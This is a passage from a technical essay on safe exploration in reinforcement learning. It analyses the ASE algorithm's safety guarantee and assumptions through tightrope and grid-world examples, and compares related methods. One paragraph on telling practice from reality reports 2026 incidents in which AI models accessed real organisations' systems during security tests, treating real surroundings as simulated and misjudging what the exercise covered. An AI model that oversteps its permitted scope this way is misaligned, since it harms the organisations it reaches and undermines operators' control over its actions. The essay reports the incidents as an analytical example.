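Roderick and colleagues tested ASE in two small simulated worlds, with five trials in each. The first is a grid world with a central island of 7×7 squares surrounded by four islands of 5×5 squares, with dangerous squares between them. The agent can jump over dangerous squares, but it has a 60% chance of slipping, so it can't judge a jump by its intended landing spot. It can practise a jump where there is safe ground on all sides and use the results to work out what the same jump would do near the edge.

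The second world is a simple platform game with platforms made of sand, ice or concrete. The material under the agent changes how it jumps, so two jumps can look the same but have different results. Distance alone is therefore a poor guide to which jumps are analogous.

They compared ASE with other safe methods and with three standard ones that take no account of safety. MBIE is the optimistic planner that ASE itself uses, without the safe set. *R-Max* treats every state-action pair as highly rewarding until it has tried that pair a fixed number of times. *ε-greedy* usually takes the action that looks best and now and then takes a random one. The table gives the average number of unsafe states that each method reached:

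| Method | Grid world | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| R-Max | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |
| ASE and the other safe methods | 0 | 0 |

The comparison with MBIE is the most informative. ASE and MBIE both plan optimistically, so the drop from about 85 unsafe states to none comes from what ASE adds: the safe set, the analogies, and the rule that practice stays inside the set. R-Max did far worse than MBIE, probably because its optimism fades so slowly. It stays optimistic about a bad action until it has tried it a set number of times, whereas MBIE's optimism shrinks as its confidence interval narrows. The ranking of the unsafe methods isn't stable, though, since R-Max reached more unsafe states than ε-greedy in the grid world and fewer in the platform game.

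The zeros are weak evidence of safety because each world had only five trials. If 45% of runs went wrong, five in a row would still go right about one time in twenty. The case for ASE's safety therefore rests mainly on the proof, which applies when the designer's information is correct, as it was in these worlds. Never leaving the first safe set would also have scored zero, but the trials show that the agent can get useful work done under such strict rules, which was far from certain.

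The other measure was the number of *suboptimal steps*, those at which the agent's behaviour was worth noticeably less than the best safe behaviour. Time spent on practice counts against an agent, so an agent scores better if it learns only what it needs. ASE took far fewer suboptimal steps than the other safe methods, including a safe version of R-Max.

This fits the way the algorithm chooses which actions to practise. The four outer islands of the grid world have 100 squares in total. If the goal is on one of these islands, an agent that expands its safe set in all directions may have to investigate squares on all four, while an agent that follows its route to the goal can ignore the other three. ASE's savings will depend on the shape of the world. On the small tightrope above, it would save almost nothing, because the walker practised nearly every action.

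In both worlds, every Δ that Roderick and colleagues supplied was either 0 or 1. An analogy with a Δ of 1 is useless for proving safety, because the total width of the interval has to be below τ/2, which is at most 0.5. So the agent relied only on perfect analogies (Δ = 0), and no trial tested a small nonzero Δ such as 0.02 or 0.05.

In both test worlds, the agent practised in one part of the world and performed in another, under the same simulated physics. The tests did not include the situation that motivated the method, in which a tightrope walker has two separate ropes that are similar but not identical. Shinde and colleagues tested their related method on a physical robot arm that had to handle unfamiliar objects safely. But their method takes the transition probabilities as given, so their demonstrations don't show how well an agent could transfer dynamics it had learned in practice.

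## What the tightrope guarantee promises and what it requires

The case for ASE's safety rests on Theorem 1 of Roderick and colleagues. It makes two promises, which hold together with probability at least 1 − δ if the designer's information is correct. One is that the agent never takes a dangerous action:

R(sₜ, aₜ) ≥ 0 for every step t.

The other limits how often the agent does badly. Write V*(s) for the value of the best safe policy from state s, and V^ASE(sₜ) for the value of the agent's own behaviour from step t onwards. The number of steps at which

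V^ASE(sₜ) < V*(sₜ) − ε

is at most a polynomial in |S|, |A|, 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/τ, 1/(1 − γ) and the *travel time* H, roughly the number of steps the agent needs to get from one safe state to another. (The paper's Definition 3 prints this inequality the wrong way round, which would put a limit on the good steps.) Theorists call an algorithm with this property *PAC-MDP*. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.

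The agent is compared only with safe policies, so it isn't penalised for scoring lower than an unsafe one. The theorem also puts no limit on when the bad steps happen. An agent could behave well for a year and then go back to practising because its plan has changed, so a designer can't name a date by which learning will be over.

### Why the agent never takes a dangerous action

All of the risk δ comes from the statistics. The agent stops updating a pair's record after m trials, so even in an endless run it computes at most |S||A|m confidence intervals from its records. If each interval misses the truth with probability at most

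δ_T = δ / (|S||A|m),

the chance that any of them ever misses is at most δ. (The two promises share δ, so the real δ_T has to be somewhat smaller.) Copying an interval from the practice rope to the real one adds no further risk, because the copy is wrong only if the original or Δ is wrong.

Assume that every interval contains the true value. The agent's list of possible outcomes is then correct for every pair that has passed the τ/2 test. The first safe set contains no dangerous pair, and its actions never lead out of it. The closure check preserves both properties whenever a batch of candidates joins the set. The agent always chooses from this set, so it never has to take a dangerous action.

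This argument holds equally at step 5 and at step 5 billion, so a δ of 0.01 means a 99% chance that the whole endless run is safe. In the other 1%, an interval may miss in the wrong direction, and the agent may then add a fatal step to its safe set and keep using it.

The safety proof doesn't use the optimistic plan or the check that the agent can get back. A designer could therefore give the agent a new goal, or a different way of choosing what to practise, without proving safety again.

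### How many trials the theorem asks for

The argument for good performance is roughly that an agent that falls more than ε short is usually practising or on its way to practise. Only m trials of each pair count, so this must eventually stop, after a time that depends on m.

The agent needs fairly accurate dynamics just to travel reliably to the place where it wants to practise. Planning H steps ahead is much like using a discount factor of 1 − 1/H, and by the simulation lemma, an error in the dynamics can then grow by a factor of about H². To keep the result small, the intervals must have a width of about 1/H². Width shrinks in proportion to √(|S|/n), so m has to be of the order of |S|H⁴. With 20 states and a travel time of 100 steps,

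m ≈ 20 × 100⁴ = 2 × 10⁹.

At one trial per second, the trials for a single state-action pair would take 63 years. With 60 pairs and up to 100 steps of travel before each trial, the limit on bad steps exceeds 10¹³.

Roderick and colleagues reply that they don't intend the bound to be tight. That seems fair, since proofs of this kind add up worst cases that rarely occur together, and the result still rules out exponential growth in these quantities. But because the bound is loose, the performance half of the theorem doesn't help anyone decide how long to let a robot practise.

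The safety half of the guarantee is much more practical, because m affects it only through the logarithm of δ_T. Suppose the designer sets m to 10,000 instead of the theorem's value, with 60 pairs and δ = 0.01. Then δ_T is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, and with τ = 0.2 and Δ = 0 the test for possible outcomes needs about 6,360 trials per pair, which fits within m. The agent is as safe as before, but the designer has no proof that it will perform well.

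### The assumptions that safety depends on

Roderick and colleagues list five assumptions, and the two promises depend on them differently:

| Assumption | Does safety depend on it? | Does near-optimal performance depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts with a safe set | Yes | Yes |
| The agent knows the minimum transition probability τ | Yes | Yes |
| The safe region is connected | No | Yes |
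| Travel time is polynomial | No | Yes |
| Every pair on some way back has a close analogue | No | Yes |

**The first safe set.** Without a safe set, the agent has to guess its first step. A set that contains a mistake is a less obvious problem. Suppose the designer includes the walk from one rope to the other but forgets that it crosses a rotten board, which gives way one time in five and leaves the walker with only dangerous actions. The proof depends on this set being correct, so the agent can still fall through the board even if everything it later proves about the ropes is right.

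Suppose the designer declares a minimum transition probability of τ = 0.2, which means that any possible outcome of a step has at least a 20% chance of happening. In fact, a careful step ends in a fall 5% of the time on both ropes. In 5,540 practice trials the walker falls about 277 times. The recorded frequency of 0.05 is below the threshold of 0.1, so the agent dismisses these falls as noise, treats a fall as impossible, and adds the real step to its safe set.

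Setting τ too low is safe but increases the number of trials, which reached 221 million for τ = 0.001. Without τ, a guarantee that lasts forever is impossible, because a practice record without falls cannot rule out a small risk of falling, and over an endless run any such risk would make a fall certain.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that no PAC-MDP algorithm exists for the goal of staying safe forever, even if the agent can learn from a simulator, because a tiny change in the dynamics can reverse which policy is best. In a version of the paper's example, a walker on a ledge can stand still or leap for another ledge. In one world, the ledge never crumbles and the leap always fails. In the other, the ledge crumbles with probability one in a million at each step, and the leap succeeds with probability one in a million.

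In the second world, standing still is certain to kill the walker in the long run, so the best policy is to leap. Leaping in the first world kills the walker at once. A few thousand trials can't distinguish the two worlds, and no fixed number would be enough for every such pair, since the one-in-a-million chance could just as well be one in a trillion. If we know that τ = 0.2, we can rule out the second world immediately.

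Other algorithms with similar guarantees also need outside information. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) reviews several that learn to meet long-run goals stated in formal logic, such as "never enter a dangerous state". One must be told which transitions have nonzero probability, others use the minimum transition probability, and another needs a simulator it can query freely.

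How much prior knowledge to require of a designer is partly a matter of taste. *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (2022) assumes a known lower bound on the transition probabilities and repeats an earlier argument that this assumption is fairly light and realistic, at least compared with knowing every possible transition. The argument is convincing for a computer protocol that makes its random choices by simulated coin flips, because a designer can read the probabilities from the code. It is less convincing for a rope in the wind, because nothing in physics keeps accidents from being arbitrarily rare.

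In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) need similar knowledge in a different form. Their system follows a known rule, and at each step a random disturbance, such as a gust of wind, pushes it. They know which disturbances can occur but not how often each one does. From a finite sample of disturbances, their method finds starting points from which the system stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε. This guarantee holds with confidence 1 − δ.

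Wu and colleagues' proof centres on the *robust invariant set*, a set of states that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. They show that if the safe region contains no such set, the system has zero probability of staying safe forever, wherever it starts. ASE's safe set has the same invariance property once the agent's actions are fixed. This justifies ASE's requirement that every possible outcome lead to another safe action, since any agent that stays safe forever has to end up in a set like this.

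Finding the set also requires knowing what can happen, but not how often. Wu and colleagues instead use their samples to estimate the chance that a system starting outside the set will reach it without an accident. They start with the list of possible disturbances, whereas ASE must infer its list of possible outcomes from counts, which requires τ.

### When the dynamics bound is too small

Safety depends on α and Δ as much as on the five assumptions, which leave them out because Roderick and colleagues treat both as inputs. A Δ that is slightly too small does no harm. Let d be the true L1 distance between two analogous pairs, and let α match their outcomes one to one. The probabilities on each rope add up to 1, so no single copied frequency can be wrong by more than half the total distance, (d + ε_T)/2.

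The agent overlooks a possible outcome only if its copied frequency is too low by more than τ/2, which can't happen while d + ε_T is below τ. The test already keeps ε_T below τ/2 − Δ. The agent's list is therefore complete whenever

d ≤ τ/2 + Δ.

With τ = 0.2, a designer who declares Δ = 0 can be wrong by up to 0.1 without endangering the walker, and one who declares Δ = 0.05 is protected up to a true difference of 0.15. The performance guarantee does not cover these errors, because the agent will plan with intervals that don't contain the true values.

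On the real rope, wind blows the walker off on one step in five, which is far outside this margin. The wind adds a fall with probability 0.2 and takes 0.2 away from the other outcomes, so d is 0.4. The walker never falls while practising the careful step, so with Δ = 0 it copies a fall frequency of zero to the real rope. The crossing takes at least two steps, so the walker has at least a 36% chance of dying on its first attempt.

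Experience on the real rope might reveal a wrong Δ in time if the difference is harmless. Suppose a careful step leaves the walker wobbling 50% of the time on the real rope and 30% on the practice rope, so the true distance is again 0.4. If the practice interval has a width of 0.1, the interval from the real rope will probably stop overlapping with the practice interval after a little over 600 real steps (with 20 states and δ_T = 10⁻⁶). The two intervals can't both be right, so Δ must be too small. ASE uses the narrower interval, but a designer could add a check that stops the agent when the two don't overlap.

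A check like this would detect a real rope that wobbles more than the practice rope, but it would not detect the wind in time if the first sign of it is a fall. The agent is least likely to safely discover the errors in Δ that matter most, so the designer needs some other reason to trust the value of Δ.

### The assumptions that only performance depends on

If any of the remaining three assumptions fails, that failure cannot put the agent in danger, but the agent may never leave the practice rope or may take an extremely long time to do so.

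The guarantee requires the safe region to be **connected**. Suppose there are two harmless rooms, with a door between them that locks behind anyone who goes through it. Staying in the first room earns 0.1 per step and staying in the second earns 1. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stays in the first room gets a value of 10, while going through the door is worth about 99. ASE won't go through because it can't prove there is a way back, so it stays about 89 below the optimal value at every step forever, and no polynomial can bound the number of suboptimal steps.

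Connectedness also makes the performance guarantee more meaningful. The theorem compares the agent with the best policy *from its current state*, so an agent that went through a one-way door into a room with no reward would look bad for one step and perfect from then on, since it could do no better inside. If every part of the safe region can be reached from every other part, an agent can't improve its measured performance by trapping itself.

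**Polynomial travel time.** An agent might have to cross a row of harmless squares where each step forward succeeds half the time and otherwise sends it back to the start. To reach the twentieth square beyond the start, it needs 20 successes in a row, which takes about 2.1 million steps on average. Reaching the fortieth would take about 2.2 trillion. The row is connected and τ is fairly large at 0.5, but if the only useful practice is at the far end, the average number of steps per trial roughly doubles with every added square. Roderick and colleagues therefore assume that H itself grows no faster than a polynomial.

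**Every pair on at least one way back needs a close analogue**, meaning a practice counterpart with Δ at most τ/4, because the agent must use the practice rope to prove things about the real one. If crouching had no counterpart in the small tightrope world of the previous section, the walker could still learn that stepping out leaves it steady or wobbling. But it couldn't prove anything about what to do while wobbling on the real rope, so it could never add the step out and would never cross, even though the crossing is safe.

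The assumption only concerns *some* way back, so the designer doesn't need an analogue for every state-action pair. Running doesn't need one, for example, because the walker has no need to run. But the designer must cover every pair the agent might need after bad luck, and these tend to be the hardest to imitate. A flight school can easily find a quiet runway for practising take-offs, but it is much harder to find a safe way to practise recovering from an engine failure at low altitude.

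### If practice is a simulator that can restart

Most designers would replace the practice rope with a computer simulation, where an agent can die any number of times. They would then have to restate the guarantee to cover only the real environment, but several of the assumptions would be easier to meet.

The agent no longer needs a safe set to practise in, because it can try any simulated action and restart afterwards. It may not need an initial safe set in the real environment either. A designer could keep the robot switched off until the agent has proved from simulated trials that a safe set exists around the robot's starting position. The first real step would then depend on α, Δ and τ, and on knowing which real state-action pairs are dangerous, rather than on someone's judgement that the surroundings are safe.

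A return path also matters less when the agent can practise in a simulator. ASE requires one mainly so that the agent can go back to practise, but the agent can use a simulator from anywhere. On the far tower, it could still learn about the next stretch of rope, so the designer might reasonably drop the return check and allow one-way trips. The closure requirement would have to stay, because safety depends on it.

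Travel time depends on where the simulator can restart. If it can start in any state, the walker can begin every trial in the middle of a wobble and collect its 4,150 crouches in 4,150 trials, instead of stepping out about 11,000 times to produce the wobbles. If it can only restart at the beginning, the row of squares is no easier to cross, because a failed step already sends the walker back there. *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* lists restarting in later states as a separate requirement, which one earlier algorithm had and another did not.

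τ is still needed even if the agent can practise in a simulator. The impossibility result in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* holds even when the agent has an exact simulator of the process it will face and can restart it after any number of deaths. If the simulator differs from reality, a valid Δ is needed as well. Trying fatal actions gives the agent more data about the simulator, but not about how far the simulator differs from the real world.

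### Telling practice from reality

Every state in the tightrope world carries a label, (prac, x) or (real, x), and the agent always reads it correctly. The guarantee depends on this, but Roderick and colleagues don't list it as an assumption, presumably because a Markov decision process lets the agent observe its state. Running is in the safe set on the practice rope, and a walker who runs falls 24% of the time. If the label reads "practice" while the walker is on the real rope, the agent may run there, even if α, Δ and τ are all correct.

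A good practice environment makes it harder for the agent to tell which rope it is on. The more alike the two ropes behave, the smaller Δ can be and the more the agent can learn from practice, but the harder it is to tell the ropes apart by their behaviour. If Δ = 0 everywhere, the agent can distinguish them only by the surroundings or a label from the designer. In an endless run, even a label that is wrong only once in 100,000 steps will eventually be wrong at a moment when it matters.

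Something similar happened in 2026 to language models, though they were not using ASE or any method with a comparable guarantee. In September the AI company Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In July Anthropic had blamed the incidents mainly on this error, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to the real internet as simulated. By September it had concluded that the reasoning was biased towards treating the surroundings as simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers replayed parts of one case with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model, Claude Mythos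 5, behaved much as before until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise covered it. A correct label is therefore useful only if the agent changes its behaviour accordingly, as ASE does by construction but these models did not reliably do.

A cautious designer could have the agent treat every doubtful situation as real, allowing an action only if it is in the safe set under both labels. That would protect a walker that can't tell the ropes apart, provided some action is safe under both labels. But the walker would never run on the practice rope, or do anything else there that might end in a fall, so it would miss most of the low-stakes mistakes it was there to make.

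## Where the mapping and the bound can come from

ASE takes α and Δ as inputs, so someone has to supply them before the agent starts. Estimating Δ directly would require trying both the practice step and the real step many times and comparing how often each outcome occurs, but the designer is afraid to let the agent take the real step.

Measuring Δ wouldn't help even if the designer accepted the danger. Suppose trials of the real pair give an interval of width ε_real, and trials of its practice counterpart give one of width ε_prac. Even if the two sets of frequencies match perfectly, the true difference could be as large as ε_real + ε_prac, so the designer can't justify a smaller Δ. Copying the practice frequencies to the real pair then gives a width of

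ε_prac + Δ ≥ ε_real + 2ε_prac,

which is worse than the ε_real that the agent already has from the real trials. With 20 states, δ_T = 10⁻⁶ and τ = 0.2, a measured Δ of 0.05 takes at least 22,100 real trials. The agent needs only about 5,540 real trials to pass the test for possible outcomes with no analogy at all. A useful Δ therefore has to rest on something other than trials of the pair in question.

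### What the designer knows about the structure

Roderick and colleagues wrote their analogies by hand. In the grid world, they set Δ = 0 for the same action taken at two squares no more than five steps apart, with α shifting every outcome by the difference in position. Slips are equally likely everywhere in that world, so the five-step limit was stricter than necessary. The far edge of each outer island is six steps from the central island, so the agent can't learn about it from the central island. It first has to add some nearer squares to its safe set and practise on those.

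With 20 states and three actions, α has 72,000 entries and Δ has another 3,600, so a designer writes a rule for the variables that make up a state, such as "keep the position and the balance, and change the rope", instead of filling in each entry. Researchers who transfer policies between ordinary tasks also use such rules, but a bad mapping is less dangerous there because the agent can learn to stop using an unhelpful policy. An ASE agent with a bad mapping may not survive its first step in the real environment.

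The usual mistake with this kind of knowledge is to leave out a variable. In the platform game, a jump from concrete always starts with an upward speed of 2, a jump from sand always starts with 1, and a jump from ice starts with either, half the time each. Only a jump that starts at 2 clears the gaps. A designer who forgot about surfaces might declare Δ = 0 between ice and concrete, when the true distance is 1, far beyond any margin for error. An agent that had practised on concrete would then treat a jump from ice as safe, even though it falls short half the time.

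At least a designer can check this claim safely, because the first island has all three surfaces and a short jump in the middle of it does no harm. (Roderick and colleagues did declare one bound that is too small. They gave all non-analogous pairs Δ = 1, although jumps from sand and concrete share no outcome and are 2 apart. The error is harmless, because ASE can't use an analogy that loose to prove a step safe.)

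### Smoothness

A designer who can't say that two places behave identically may still be able to say that nearby places behave similarly. A function is *Lipschitz* with constant L if it changes by at most L per unit of distance. Applied to dynamics, this means that once α has matched the outcomes, two pairs a distance x apart differ by at most

Δ = L · x.

Suppose the practice rope hangs 1 metre above the ground and the real one 401 metres, and the wind strengthens gradually with height. The designer is confident that matched steps differ by at most 0.0005 for every metre of height between the ropes, so Δ = 0.0005 × 400 = 0.2. With τ = 0.2, ASE's guarantee requires Δ to be at most τ/4 = 0.05. The bound is four times too large, so the guarantee does not apply to using practice on the low rope to learn about the high one.

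The designer could hang more ropes in between. Once the agent has proved the steps on one rope safe, it can practise there and carry the results up to the next. The table assumes 20 possible outcomes for each step and δ_T = 10⁻⁶, and counts the trials of a single kind of step:

| Gap between ropes | Δ | Trials on each rope | Ropes to practise on | Total trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 0.2 | no number is enough | – | – |
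| 100 m | 0.05 | 22,100 | 4 | 88,600 |
| 67 m | 0.033 | 12,500 | 6 | 74,700 |
| 40 m | 0.02 | 8,650 | 10 | 86,500 |
| 20 m | 0.01 | 6,830 | 20 | 136,700 |

The total is smallest when Δ is τ/6 for each gap. The agent can learn from falls only on the lowest rope, because on all the others it may practise only what it has already proved safe.

If L is somewhat too small, the walker is still safe. When α matches outcomes one to one, the previous section's margin allows a true difference of up to τ/2 + Δ. For ropes 100 metres apart that is 0.15, so the true constant could be three times the declared one. But the steepest measured change gives only a lower bound on L, and measurements on the lower ropes would not reveal a sudden change higher up, such as turbulence from a neighbouring roof that affects everything above 350 metres.

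Two methods from 2026 assume smoothness of the danger itself and take the dynamics as known. The agent of Shinde and colleagues may treat a state x as free of immediate danger if some state z in its safe set satisfies

u(z) + L · d(x, z) + ε ≤ the danger threshold,

where u(z) is the upper bound on the danger score at z, d(x, z) is the distance and ε allows for noise. The bounds come from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model in which a function called a *kernel* sets how much a reading in one place reveals about another. With their kernel, the correlation drops to 0.61 at a distance of one "lengthscale" and to 0.01 at three. If the constant and the kernel are right, the scores stay within their bounds with high probability.

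Shinde and colleagues tested the grid version in 80 runs on eight maps with hazards such as craters. Although the robot moved in the intended direction only 35% of the time, it reached its goal in every run without breaking the safety limit. With an earlier method that ignores randomness, it broke the limit in 65% of runs. In continuous space, it broke the limit in 29 of 425 runs with the new method and in about half with the earlier one. Shinde and colleagues attribute the new method's failures mainly to badly chosen kernel parameters, which makes these failures a rare measurement of the harm a wrong similarity claim can do.

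A lengthscale that is too long makes the agent overconfident about places it hasn't seen, and one that is too short makes it too cautious. Some of the tests used a lengthscale fitted to dense samples of the whole map, taken in advance. A robot on a real crater field couldn't collect those samples without driving into the craters.

The other method comes from Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*. Its agent moves deterministically and knows where each action leads, but doesn't know how safe or how rewarding any state is. It estimates both by averaging noisy readings taken within a distance λ, and the error is at most

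Lλ + (a noise term that shrinks with more readings).

This has the same form as ASE's ε_T + Δ, with Lλ in place of Δ. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state and exploration ends after finitely many steps with a policy within 2β̄/(1 − γ) of the best safe one. The designer picks the accuracy β̄, which must exceed Lλ. With their settings of L = 0.08, λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the policy could fall short by 16 or more, on a scale of 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

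They then simulated a rover on a 40 × 40 grid of Martian terrain, where slopes above 29° counted as unsafe. Exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing and caused no violations, while a Gaussian-process method took 10.73 seconds and caused one. They also report certifying 1,979 states as safe, compared with 674 for the Gaussian-process method. The larger number can't be right for a single map, since the grid has only 1,600 squares and a sixth of them are unsafe.

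Murali and colleagues reused L = 0.08 from an earlier test on randomly generated grids. Using it on the Martian map means assuming that a slope near 29° changes by no more than about 3.5° from one square to the next. The slope could easily change by more than that at a crater rim. If it does, the agent can certify an unsafe square from good readings next to it, and the proof no longer applies. One run without violations is weak evidence that this value of L was right.

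### When two decision processes count as the same

A more formal tradition defines similarity between whole decision processes. A *homomorphism* maps each state s of one process to a state f(s) of another, and each action a in s to an action g_s(a). Rewards must agree exactly, and so must the probabilities of moving between groups of states:

R(s, a) = R′(f(s), g_s(a)),

Σ P(s, a, u) = P′(f(s), g_s(a), f(s′)),

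where the sum runs over every state u that f sends to the same place as s′. The best policy for the smaller process is then also best for the larger one. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, use a cross-shaped maze of 25 squares with a reward in the centre. Going south in the north arm is equivalent to going north in the south arm, so the maze shrinks to seven states, the centre and one for each distance from it.

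Exact homomorphisms are fragile, because the slightest change in a probability breaks the match. Taylor and colleagues point out that they therefore work badly when the probabilities are estimates from data. Ravindran and Barto relaxed the conditions and bounded the loss. If rewards match and lie between 0 and 1, and the total variation distance between matched transitions is at most ε, then the best policy of the small process changes in value by at most

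2γε / (1 − γ)²

when an agent uses it in the large one. This is twice the bound in the simulation lemma. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001 it comes to 19.8 on a scale of 100.

*Bisimulation metrics* replace the yes-or-no match with a distance. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2004, online 2012), introduced them for these problems. The distance between states s and u is

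d(s, u) = max over a of { c_r |R(s, a) − R(u, a)| + c_p K(P(s, a), P(u, a)) },

where c_r and c_p are weights that add up to at most 1. K is the cheapest way to turn one set of next-state probabilities into the other, when moving probability between two states costs their distance d. Since d appears on both sides, the computation starts with all distances at zero and repeats until they settle. Shifting probability from "steady" to "slightly less steady" then costs little, and shifting it to "fallen" costs a lot, whereas the L1 distance treats both shifts alike.

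Taylor and colleagues extended the metric to compare different actions, so that, like Δ, it applies to state-action pairs. They proved that the best achievable values of two states differ by at most d/c_r. The proof requires c_p to be at least γ, so when γ is 0.99, the weight c_r is at most 0.01. A distance of 0.1 then allows a difference in value of 10.

Castro and Precup (2010), in *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs*, used such distances to decide which actions to transfer from a small task to a large one, and found the metric too pessimistic. One cause is that the formula takes the maximum over actions, so two states are far apart if a single action differs, even one that no sensible policy would take. Δ avoids this because each pair of actions has its own bound.

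A designer can't compute a bisimulation distance to use as Δ for an unfamiliar rope, because the formula needs the transition probabilities of both processes, so the same circularity arises. The distance is more useful for comparing two simulators whose probabilities are known. It also depends on rewards, which differ greatly between a fall onto grass and a fatal fall. Running on the practice rope is therefore far from running on the real one under this metric, even if the walker falls equally often on both. That is reasonable for predicting value, but it hides the match in dynamics that ASE relies on.

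The loss bounds also give a weaker guarantee. If the true distance is twice the claimed one, the possible loss doubles, which a designer with a cost limit might tolerate. But the loss bounds, like the simulation lemma, can't rule out a rare fatal outcome. According to *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018), an abstraction with no loss bound can leave the agent "arbitrarily worse off in the true environment".

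Another reason Roderick and colleagues did not sort states into groups is that similarity often fades with distance. Ropes at 1 and 101 metres are close enough for ASE, and so are ropes at 101 and 201 metres, but ropes at 1 and 201 metres are not. Any sorting would have to separate two similar ropes or group two dissimilar ones, a problem that pairwise bounds avoid.

### Learning an analogy from data

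An agent might infer an analogy from patterns in what it has already tried, instead of being given one. *Can Agents Learn by Analogy?* (Sun and Huang, 2020) does this with *matrix completion*. For each possible next state, the agent keeps a table of the probability of reaching it from every state (the rows) with every action (the columns). If the world is regular, many rows are combinations of others (the table has "low rank"), and the agent can calculate missing entries from known ones.

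Their example is a slippery floor with squares 1, 2 and 3 in the top row and 4, 5 and 6 below. A move goes in the intended direction 60% of the time and slips to either side 20% of the time each. This table gives the probability of reaching square 2, with one entry removed:

| From | Up | Down | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Square 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
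| Square 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Square 5 | 0.6 | ? | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The full table has rank 3, so three of its rows are enough to build the fourth. This is only possible if the missing entry is 0, so the agent can conclude, without trying it, that moving down from square 5 never leads to square 2. If every inferred entry were accurate to within τ/2, ASE could use these entries to find the possible outcomes of untried steps.

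But suppose a fault in the floor makes the true entry 0.2. The table then has rank 4, and the calculation still returns 0. None of the other 15 entries reveals the error, so nothing protects an agent that relies on the answer.

Matrix completion also needs enough known entries, spread out at random. In a dangerous world the missing entries aren't random, because the agent avoids actions that might kill it. Sun and Huang aimed to reduce the number of trials, not to prevent accidents, and their exploration rule sometimes picks a random action. They compare their method to a person who gets hurt jumping from a second-floor window and so never jumps from the third floor, but a safe explorer has to avoid the second-floor jump too.

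An agent can also learn a homomorphism directly. *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* describes a method that trains a mapping by reducing a loss, and includes a proof that, for a deterministic process, the mapping becomes exact when the loss reaches 0. Training normally stops before then, and the proof doesn't give a Δ for the remaining error.

A designer could test a learned mapping on real steps that are known to be harmless. If 60 randomly chosen pairs are all within the declared Δ, the designer can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such pairs are, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.046. Up to one pair in twenty could still exceed Δ, and the result applies only to the kind of pair sampled. For example, harmless steps near the platform may be sheltered from the wind that makes the middle of the rope dangerous.

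A safety harness would let the walker try the dangerous steps too, without being harmed by a fall, so the designer could measure how the real rope behaves in the real wind. But a harness adds weight and may steady the walker, which makes the harnessed rope a second practice rope. It needs its own Δ for the difference the harness makes. This difference may be much easier to bound from physics than the difference between a rope in the garden and one between two towers.

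## A guide trained where violations are allowed: SaGui

A designer doesn't need to bound how far the dynamics differ if the practice environment matches the real one in everything that affects harm. SaGui (short for "safe guide") relies on such a match. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, start with an agent in a laboratory or simulator. It observes how much harm each step does but has no information about its eventual task. There is no limit on the damage it may do there while it learns to move around safely. The policy it learns is the *guide*. In the real environment, the guide protects a second policy, the *student*, while the student learns the task.

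One guide can serve many students when their tasks differ but the safety requirement is the same. For example, a warehouse robot has to avoid the shelves whatever item it is fetching. SaGui aims only to keep the expected cost within a limit, which is a weaker guarantee than ASE's that the agent is never unsafe.

### From real states to practice states

The real environment has features that the practice environment lacks, most obviously the goal. A function Ξ (the Greek capital xi) gives a practice state Ξ(s) for each real state s. To use the guide in state s, the robot does whatever the guide would do in Ξ(s):

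π_real(a | s) = π_guide(a | Ξ(s)).

Unlike ASE's α, Ξ connects two separate decision processes, and it can send many real states to the same practice state.

Write Q_π(s, a) for the expected total cost, with discounting, of taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. Yang and colleagues make three assumptions:

1. The agent has the same actions in both environments.
2. The practice cost limit is no higher than the real one: ℓ_prac ≤ ℓ_real.
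3. If Ξ(s) = Ξ(s′), then Q_π(s, a) = Q_π(s′, a) for every action a and every real policy π.

Under the third assumption, Ξ may merge two real states only if the same behaviour has exactly the same expected cost from both. The merged states can differ in any other way, including in where the agent goes next.

Taken literally, this assumption rules out the case the method is meant for. Let s and s′ differ only in the position of the goal, which is in the open in s and behind a hazard in s′. A policy that drives straight at the goal causes no violations from s but many from s′. Ξ does not depend on the goal, so Ξ(s) = Ξ(s′), and the assumption fails.

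The assumption is easy to repair, because the proof uses only policies that choose their actions from Ξ(s). If the assumption covers only these policies, Ξ can safely drop the goal's position, since a policy without that information can't steer toward the goal. The repaired assumption no longer covers the student, though, because the student needs the goal's position to reach the goal.

### Why the guide stays within the limit

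Yang and colleagues define the practice environment as an average of the real one. Each practice state x stands for the group of real states with Ξ(s) = x. Every state in the group has a weight w(s), and the weights in a group add up to 1. The practice costs and dynamics are then

c_prac(x, a) = Σ w(s) c(s, a),

P_prac(x′ | x, a) = Σ w(s) P(Ξ(s′) = x′ | s, a),

where both sums run over the real states in the group.

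The main step is to show that the guide has the same expected cost in both environments. Let Q(s, a) be its expected cost in the real one. This is the cost of one step plus the discounted cost of what follows:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Σ π_guide(a′ | Ξ(s′)) Q(s′, a′),

where the sums run over s′ and a′. By the third assumption, Q is the same for every state in a group, so we can write it as q(x, a). Averaging both sides over the group with the weights w gives

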